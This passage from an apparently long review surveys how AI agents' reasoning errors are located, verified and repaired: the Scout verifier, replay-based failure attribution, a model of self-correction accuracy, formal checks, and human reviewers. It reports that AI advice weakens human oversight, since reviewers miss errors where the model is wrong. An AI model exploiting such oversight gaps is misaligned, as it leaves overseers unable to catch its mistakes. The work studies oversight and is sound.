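Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled software and terminal runs. Gemini 3 Flash, which could see the labels, wrote an explanation for every step and revised it until its verdicts matched the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations. It then wrote its own, and reinforcement learning rewarded the ones with accurate verdicts.

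If *R*c is the share of correct steps that Scout accepts and *R*i is the share of incorrect steps that it rejects, the main part of the reward for a faulty run is

*R*c × *R*i

Like the F1 score used in ProcessBench, this gives zero to a verifier that accepts every step, whereas an average would give it half the maximum score. A smaller part of the reward depends on whether Scout judges the whole run correctly, which provides a training signal before Scout can locate any errors.

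Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger frontier models, and that this skill carried over to science runs, which it had never seen in training. The held-out test set has 258 software and terminal runs. But the paper's localization tables cover only the six frontier models, so Scout's lead is harder to assess than its results in choosing among finished runs. The evidence of transfer is also limited, because the science set has only 38 faulty runs.

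To choose among runs, Scout estimates the probability that each one is correct, and a program keeps the run with the highest estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, while choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3%. The benchmark has 89 tasks with five runs each, so Scout's gain amounts to seven or eight tasks. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified (75.6% to 78.0%) and on science tasks (50.1% to 53.2%). Most of Scout's training runs were on terminal tasks. If some of those tasks are also in Terminal-Bench 2.0, familiarity could explain part of the larger gain there.

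Selecting among runs works only if at least one has already succeeded, because selection doesn't repair a failed run. It also doesn't use the location of any mistake, and Gan and colleagues' results show that a verifier can be good at choosing answers but poor at locating errors. Outside a test environment, rejecting a run also wouldn't restore any files it had deleted.

### Whether the labelled step is where the run was lost

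Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether labels of this kind identify the step that caused a failure. They took 47 failed runs by a Qwen agent on software tasks, rebuilt the state of the environment at many points in each run, and let the agent continue from there again and again. If *V*ₜ is the agent's chance of success after step *t*, the loss at that step is

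loss = *V*ₜ₋₁ − *V*ₜ

In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before Step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it. Step 6 was only a file search, but it led the agent to focus on the wrong part of the program.

Four OpenAI models then looked for the first mistake using the Traverse instructions. They named the step with the largest loss in only 7 of their 188 answers. For 66% of the steps they named, the measured chance of success did not fall. A human annotator labelled some of the same runs, and there was also no fall for 5 of the 10 labelled steps that were tested.

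The figure of 7 in 188 makes the labels look worse than they are, because the measurements are noisy. In simulations, Shen and colleagues' procedure found the step with the largest loss only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances of success also declined gradually over many steps, so there was no single turning point. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated customer-service tasks, where replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures.

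A step can also be a mistake without any measured loss. If an agent nearly always makes a certain mistake at a certain point, its chance of success is already low just before that point, so the mistake hardly lowers it. Shen and colleagues' measure shows where this agent's chance of success fell, which may not be where its reasoning first went wrong.

The first question matters more to someone deciding when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at the first point where a fresh run had a clearly better chance would raise success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model had labelled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The comparison favours the measured points because it assumes that using them would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, whereas the newest models flagged 8 of 10 successful runs. But the advantage remained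 when the team restarted 30 of the failed runs, eight times each. The fresh runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing.

### Repairing a run from the located step

When an agent tends to repeat a mistake, sending it back to the right step won't be enough, and someone has to change what it does there. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that turns a guess about the faulty step into an edit, then replays the run to see whether the outcome changes. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, made this kind of repair into a test for 13 models. They used 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop:

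1. A model reads the failed run, picks a step and writes one replacement action.
2. The program restores the shop to its state before that step and carries out the new action.
3. The original agent continues from there five times.
4. As a control, the program does the same with the agent's original action.

The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate of the control. Without the control, lucky second tries would count as skill in diagnosis, because the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time after its own action at a randomly chosen step.

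The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the worst, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3. There were too few failures for the difference between any two models to be statistically reliable. Five of the failures were too hard for any of the 13 models.

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email at Step 43. Nine models rewrote the email. After each rewrite, the agent succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one for the control. Three other models went back to Step 34 and looked up an order instead. The agent succeeded three times for two of them and once for the third, compared with none for the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at Step 42, one step before the email. The agent failed all five times after this change, although it succeeded three times with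 its original action. An exact-match score would count the useful change at Step 34 and the harmful one at Step 42 as equally wrong.

Across all the failures, models that more often picked the same step as the other models were only somewhat better at repair (rank correlation 0.43). But the test doesn't measure only how well a model locates the mistake, because repair also requires knowing the right action.

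Real refunds and emails can't be undone like this, so Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs as they unfolded. Before each irreversible action, the model could allow the action or replace it, but it could intervene only once. GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions raised the success rate on the failing runs by 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it read the same runs afterwards and knew they had failed. For the three other models that did both tasks, the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance.

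An exact location may not be necessary if the agent can return to an earlier state. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) predicted a range of steps likely to contain a planted error in grade-school maths, and restarted a team of agents from the first step in that range. With their best method, the agents solved 68% to 77% of the problems, about the same as the 67% to 76% they solved when restarted from the single most likely step. In both cases, the agents also saw the failed attempt and were told not to repeat its mistakes.

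Agents that work through a screen, mouse and keyboard often have to undo their own actions, but Bang, Park and colleagues found in *Lost in Recovery* (2026) that they rarely try. Explicitly asking the agents to return to an earlier state raised their success at doing so by an average of 17.86 percentage points. A few retries helped one agent more when the researchers restored an earlier state for it than when it restarted the task. This held even when they chose the state at random, so part of the benefit came from keeping some progress rather than from knowing where the error was.

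The benefit mostly disappeared when agents had to do the undoing themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on whole tasks rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while that of EvoCUA-32B, an open model that was very poor at undoing, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so either change could be due to chance. Bang and colleagues did find that a failed undo can make things worse because the agent carries on as if it had worked. In one case, an agent scrolled down to find Times New Roman in a font menu that was no longer on the screen.

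## Deciding where outside checking is most needed

People who rely on a model's reasoning can rarely check all of it. They can get outside help with four steps: deciding whether there is an error, finding it, fixing it, and checking the fix. When that help is limited, the best step to use it on depends mostly on how often the model is right to begin with.

### Accuracy after one round of correction

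Suppose that a verifier judges every answer, the model revises the answers that the verifier flags, and each revision replaces the original. Five rates determine the result:

- *A* is the share of answers that are right at the start.
- *r* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier flags.
- *s* is the share of right answers that the verifier leaves alone.
- *c* is the repair rate, the share of flagged wrong answers that the revision makes right.
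- *b* is the breakage rate, the share of flagged right answers that the revision makes wrong.

accuracy after one round = *A* − *A*(1 − *s*)*b* + (1 − *A*)*rc*

The term *A*(1 − *s*)*b* is the loss of right answers, and (1 − *A*)*rc* is the gain from repairs. The formula for backtracking has the same form, but this one separates the verdict (*r* and *s*) from the revision (*c* and *b*). This formula has no separate term for locating the error, which helps mainly by raising *c*. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for single factual claims.

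Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, with *r* = 0.7, *s* = 0.67, *c* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4. The values of *r* and *s* are close to what Samanta and colleagues measured when models judged their own answers, while *c* and *b* are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 start out right. The verifier flags 297 of these, and the model changes about 119 of them to wrong answers. The verifier also flags 70 of the 100 wrong answers, and the model fixes 14. Accuracy falls from 90% to 79.5%.

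The table shows what each improvement would buy, for this model and for one that starts at 30% with the same rates:

| Change | Starting at 90% | Starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 35.8% |
| The verifier flags every wrong answer (*r* = 1) | 80.1% | 40.0% |
| The repair rate doubles (*c* = 0.4) | 80.9% | 45.6% |
| The breakage rate halves (*b* = 0.2) | 85.5% | 37.8% |
| The verifier leaves every right answer alone (*s* = 1) | 91.4% | 39.8% |
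| The verdict is always right (*r* = *s* = 1) | 92.0% | 44.0% |
| The verdict is always right and the repair rate doubles | 94.0% | 58.0% |

For the stronger model, catching more errors barely helps while the verifier still flags right answers as wrong. Even if the verifier caught every error and the model repaired them all, accuracy would be 88.1%, which is lower than if the answers were left alone. At the original repair rate, the verifier would have to pass 96% of right answers to match the accuracy of leaving them alone.

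More rounds of self-correction make this worse. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models the process by applying the same kind of formula in each round. With the rates above, accuracy would fall from 79.5% to 71.9%, then to 66.3%, and eventually settle at about 51%. A model that started at 30% would rise towards the same level.

In practice, the rates vary by round and by question format. Samanta and colleagues found that models became much worse at recognising right answers in later rounds, though this is partly a selection effect, because answers that the model accepts early leave the loop. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that models kept their right answers to multiple-choice questions but rarely abandoned wrong ones, so both breakage and repair were low. The formula therefore needs rates measured on the task it is applied to.

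### Verdict or location

Tyen and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to self-correction is finding the mistake, since PaLM 2 fixed about twice as many wrong answers when given the mistake's true location as when given a random one. Samanta and colleagues argue instead that the main obstacle is judging whether an answer is wrong. Their models did much better when an oracle made that judgment than when they made it themselves, even though they still had to find the faulty step on their own.

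The two positions overlap, because Tyen and colleagues' mistake-finding task includes a verdict. Which one fits better depends on the model's starting accuracy. In the example, giving the model the true location doubles the repair rate, roughly as it did for PaLM 2, and a better verdict ends false alarms. These improvements help equally when the model starts at about 51% accuracy. Location helps more below that, and the verdict helps more above it.

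In four of Tyen and colleagues' five tasks, only 15% of the answers were right. At the example's rates, doubling repairs would raise that accuracy by 12 points, while ending false alarms would raise it by 2. Samanta and colleagues' models started at about 52% accuracy, close to the point where the two changes would help equally. That point depends on the rates, but when a model gets most answers right, outside help is more useful for judging whether an answer is right than for repairing wrong ones.

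Locating an error matters most when we already know there is one. If a program has failed a test, for example, we know it contains an error, so false alarms are no longer a concern. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early study, also found that models were better at judging than at explaining. When models' judgements were used to choose among several summaries, yes-or-no verdicts on whether a summary had flaws worked better than written criticisms, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

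Sometimes a model can't correct an error even when told that it exists and where it is. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* calls detection the bottleneck, but its method also gives the model the correct reference value for each claim the method flags. Without that value, the model has almost no chance of correcting an obscure fact it never learned.

### Spending a limited number of checks

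In the example that starts at 90%, the verifier flags 367 of the 1,000 answers, but only 70 of those are wrong. Suppose that a person who never makes mistakes has time for 100 checks, and that every answer they don't get to stays as it was. They could use the time in three ways:

- **Check answers at random.** They would find 10 wrong answers, and the model would fix 2 of them.
- **Check flagged answers.** They would find 19 wrong answers, and the model would fix about 4.
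- **Check changed answers.** The model first revises all 367 flagged answers, and the person compares the old and new versions where they differ. They would find 7 to 11 of the 14 successful repairs.

Checking changes works best because the person can skip the many flagged answers that the model leaves unchanged. The revision makes 119 right answers wrong, fixes 14 wrong ones, and replaces up to 56 wrong answers with other wrong ones, so the person has between 133 and 189 changes to check. Comparing two answers may take longer than judging one, but the person can focus on where the two lines of reasoning diverge.

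Checking flagged answers becomes better than checking changes if the person can help enough with the repair. It finds 19 wrong answers, so it comes out ahead once the person's explanations or corrections raise the repair rate to somewhere above half. A specialist with time to write explanations is more likely to achieve that than someone clicking through a queue.

People also make mistakes when choosing between an original answer and a revised one. Of the 133 revisions that changed whether the answer was correct, 119 (89%) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who judged 80% of these pairs correctly would accept about 11 good revisions and 24 bad ones, and would do better by always keeping the original. A sensible rule is to keep the first answer unless the checker can say what is wrong with it.

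How much checking a system needs also depends on how well its warnings pick out its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching a reliability target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation choosing between systems could save more by comparing how much review each needs than by comparing their accuracy.

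Running inexpensive checks first can also reduce costs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) distinguishes weak verification, such as a model's score, from strong verification, such as running code or asking a person, and uses the weak score to decide when to run the strong check. Hajihashemi (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, keeps several weak verifiers and learns which to use as the subject or difficulty changes. On sets of reasoning problems, this was more accurate and cost less than relying on any single verifier. Both approaches assume the strong check is correct, which is reasonable for arithmetic but less so when the check is done by a person who may be tired.

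### What programs can locate

A calculator can check the arithmetic in every step of a trace and identify exactly where it is wrong, but it cannot check whether the model has calculated the right thing. In the theatre-ticket problem, every line would pass, because the arithmetic is right and the only error is the £9 added for each adult ticket. A rule that the number of tickets must be whole would reject the answer, but would not locate the error.

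Calculators may also become less useful as models improve. By Li's count, calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors on grade-school maths problems but only 22% of DeepSeek's, whose errors more often lay in the set-up or logic. Li had few DeepSeek errors to classify, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Tests are a strong check on code, but they usually identify only the input that fails, and they miss any fault they don't exercise. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models that received test results were better at fixing syntax errors and crashes than faulty logic and slow algorithms. The paper counts an error as fixed if the next version passes more tests, so some of the "fixed" programs may still have been wrong.

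Proof assistants such as Lean can check an entire formal argument and show exactly where it fails. But most reasoning is in ordinary language, so a model has to translate it first. In *ProofFlow* (2025), translation errors were the largest source of failure, at 32% to 47% of all step outcomes depending on the set-up. Most of the faulty translations had valid syntax but changed the meaning of the original.

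A failure in Lean may therefore come from the mathematics or from the translation. *Magenta* (2026) uses a model to classify the failure, because a translation error requires new Lean code and a mathematical error requires new reasoning. A successful check can also be misleading if the formal statement doesn't match the original problem. *Magenta* uses another model to compare the two, so its final result is less certain than Lean's. El Louadi's measurements showed that the formal statements are often short enough for an expert to read.

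*LeanSide* (2026) gives an idea of how often this goes wrong. The system used Lean to check 137 proofs that people wrote in ordinary language. It rarely accepted a faulty or incomplete proof, but it marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. It therefore passed only 73% of correct proofs, not much more than the 67% in the example. A mathematician can dismiss a false alarm, but a model that automatically revised every flagged proof could introduce errors into many correct ones.

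Formalising an argument can also reveal errors that models overlook. While using *M2F* (2026), a system that translates textbooks and papers into Lean, researchers found a mistake in the statement of a benchmark problem, and an expert then confirmed it. GPT-5.2 Pro and other leading models had checked the same statement and missed the mistake. This is a single case, but such errors are hard to catch by reading because a flawed statement can look reasonable.

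ReasonDiag, a tool Chen and colleagues built for displaying traces, combines formal checking with fact-checking. A model translates each step into logic, a solver tests whether the step follows from its premises, and another program searches the web for evidence about factual claims. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a prompt from BIG-Bench Mistake caught 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of its flags were right.

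The low precision is partly deliberate. The solver flags any step that relies on an unstated assumption, and the fact-checker flags any claim for which it finds no source. Chen and colleagues argue that dismissing false alarms takes less effort than searching a whole trace for missed errors. That may be true for a person reading one trace, but flagging this freely would be a poor choice for automatic revision.

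Trained verifiers can judge steps that no program can formalise, and can locate errors by step number in each trace. However, they can miss errors unlike those in their training data. Formal tools may help to train them. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise a verifier for proofs in ordinary language, and its error classes include missing cases and unjustified assumptions, which a calculator cannot detect. With any trained verifier, a person still has to set the threshold for flagging a step and sort through the flagged steps.

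### People as checkers

People remain the most common outside check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Early research on helping human reviewers was encouraging. Saunders and colleagues had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight model-written criticisms. The writers considered about the same share of the reviewers' criticisms valid in both cases.

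In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to find them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

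The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines. Both studies mostly measured whether a model's criticism helps people find flaws. They provide less evidence about what happens when the model is wrong and the person would have been right.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, examined exactly that. The team, led by Sampura Research, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some asked whether a statement was true, others whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as theirs. They worked alone or with one of two kinds of help:

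- Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each.
- Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

The results below compare people's answers with what the same models had answered on their own:

| Help | People right overall | People right where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
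| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

The overall scores barely moved because people did better on questions that the AI got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. The help removed much of the reason for having people check at all, but it could seem harmless to someone who looked only at overall accuracy. Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. On questions about lying, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

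Shi and colleagues did not assign people to conditions at random, so the experiment does not prove that the help caused the drop. The AI answers used for comparison were also different from the advice people saw, and on two of the eight question sets the comparison models could search the web while the assistants could not. Still, the drop was similar for two models and two kinds of help. No task involved naming the first faulty step in a trace, so the effect on localization is unknown.

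*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) supports this with more controlled evidence. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given difficult questions that they could always decline to answer, and the AI's advice was wrong by design. When the advice was available, people almost stopped declining, were right about a third as often, and were nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiments show how people respond to bad advice, but they don't measure whether AI help is harmful on average.

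Unaided people remain valuable because they make different mistakes from models. In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. People's errors also correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60). A person was therefore a better source of a second opinion than another model, even though people were slightly less accurate overall. Choosing when to use that opinion is hard. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet and the people would have reached 78.0% accuracy. But across 260 set-ups, even the best automatic rule in each did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the two alone.

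Asking people to check more carefully may not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but missed defects that caused no visible failure because they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed those defects. They were equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In *Confirmation bias* (2026), people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A useful instruction therefore specifies the evidence to look for, such as the result of a particular test.

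People seem to be most useful for judging whether a result makes sense. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who introduced, caught and fixed each error. The human often caught problems that required scientific judgement, particularly by looking at plots, while the AI agents worked through code and logs. The human made only one fix, to the link between the agents and the X-ray equipment. The agents also caught the human's slips, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. The study covers only a few experiments and has no comparison group, but this division of labour fits the other evidence.

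### A procedure for a small budget

1. **Measure the rates.** Take a sample of questions with reliable answers, run one round of correction and keep both versions of every answer. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) calls this kind of comparison a paired audit. Small samples can mislead: a verifier that passes 96 of 100 right answers could have a true pass rate anywhere from 90% to 99%, and in the 90% example, the low end of that range would still lose accuracy.
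2. **Run the inexpensive programs on everything.** Calculators, existing tests and simple rules (such as "the number of tickets must be whole") can settle some verdicts before a person or a large model gets involved. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) uses the same order, ruling out steps that break explicit constraints before calling a verifier.
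3. **Decide what the people should do.** If the model is usually right and no program can give a verdict, they should judge flagged or changed answers. If the answers are already known to be wrong, they should look for the first faulty step. If several attempts from a sound prefix have failed, they should write the next step themselves.
4. **Get the person's verdict before showing the model's.** Shi and colleagues propose this, and also suggest showing people evidence without the model's conclusion. They did not test either idea, but both should preserve more of the disagreements that make a human check worth paying for.
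5. **Check the repair before accepting it.** If the repair involves an action that cannot be undone, the check has to come before the action.
6. **Save some checks for answers that nobody flagged.** In the example, 30 of the 633 unflagged answers are wrong, so 50 random checks would find about two. That is a poor return in repairs, but without such checks nobody would learn what the verifier is missing.
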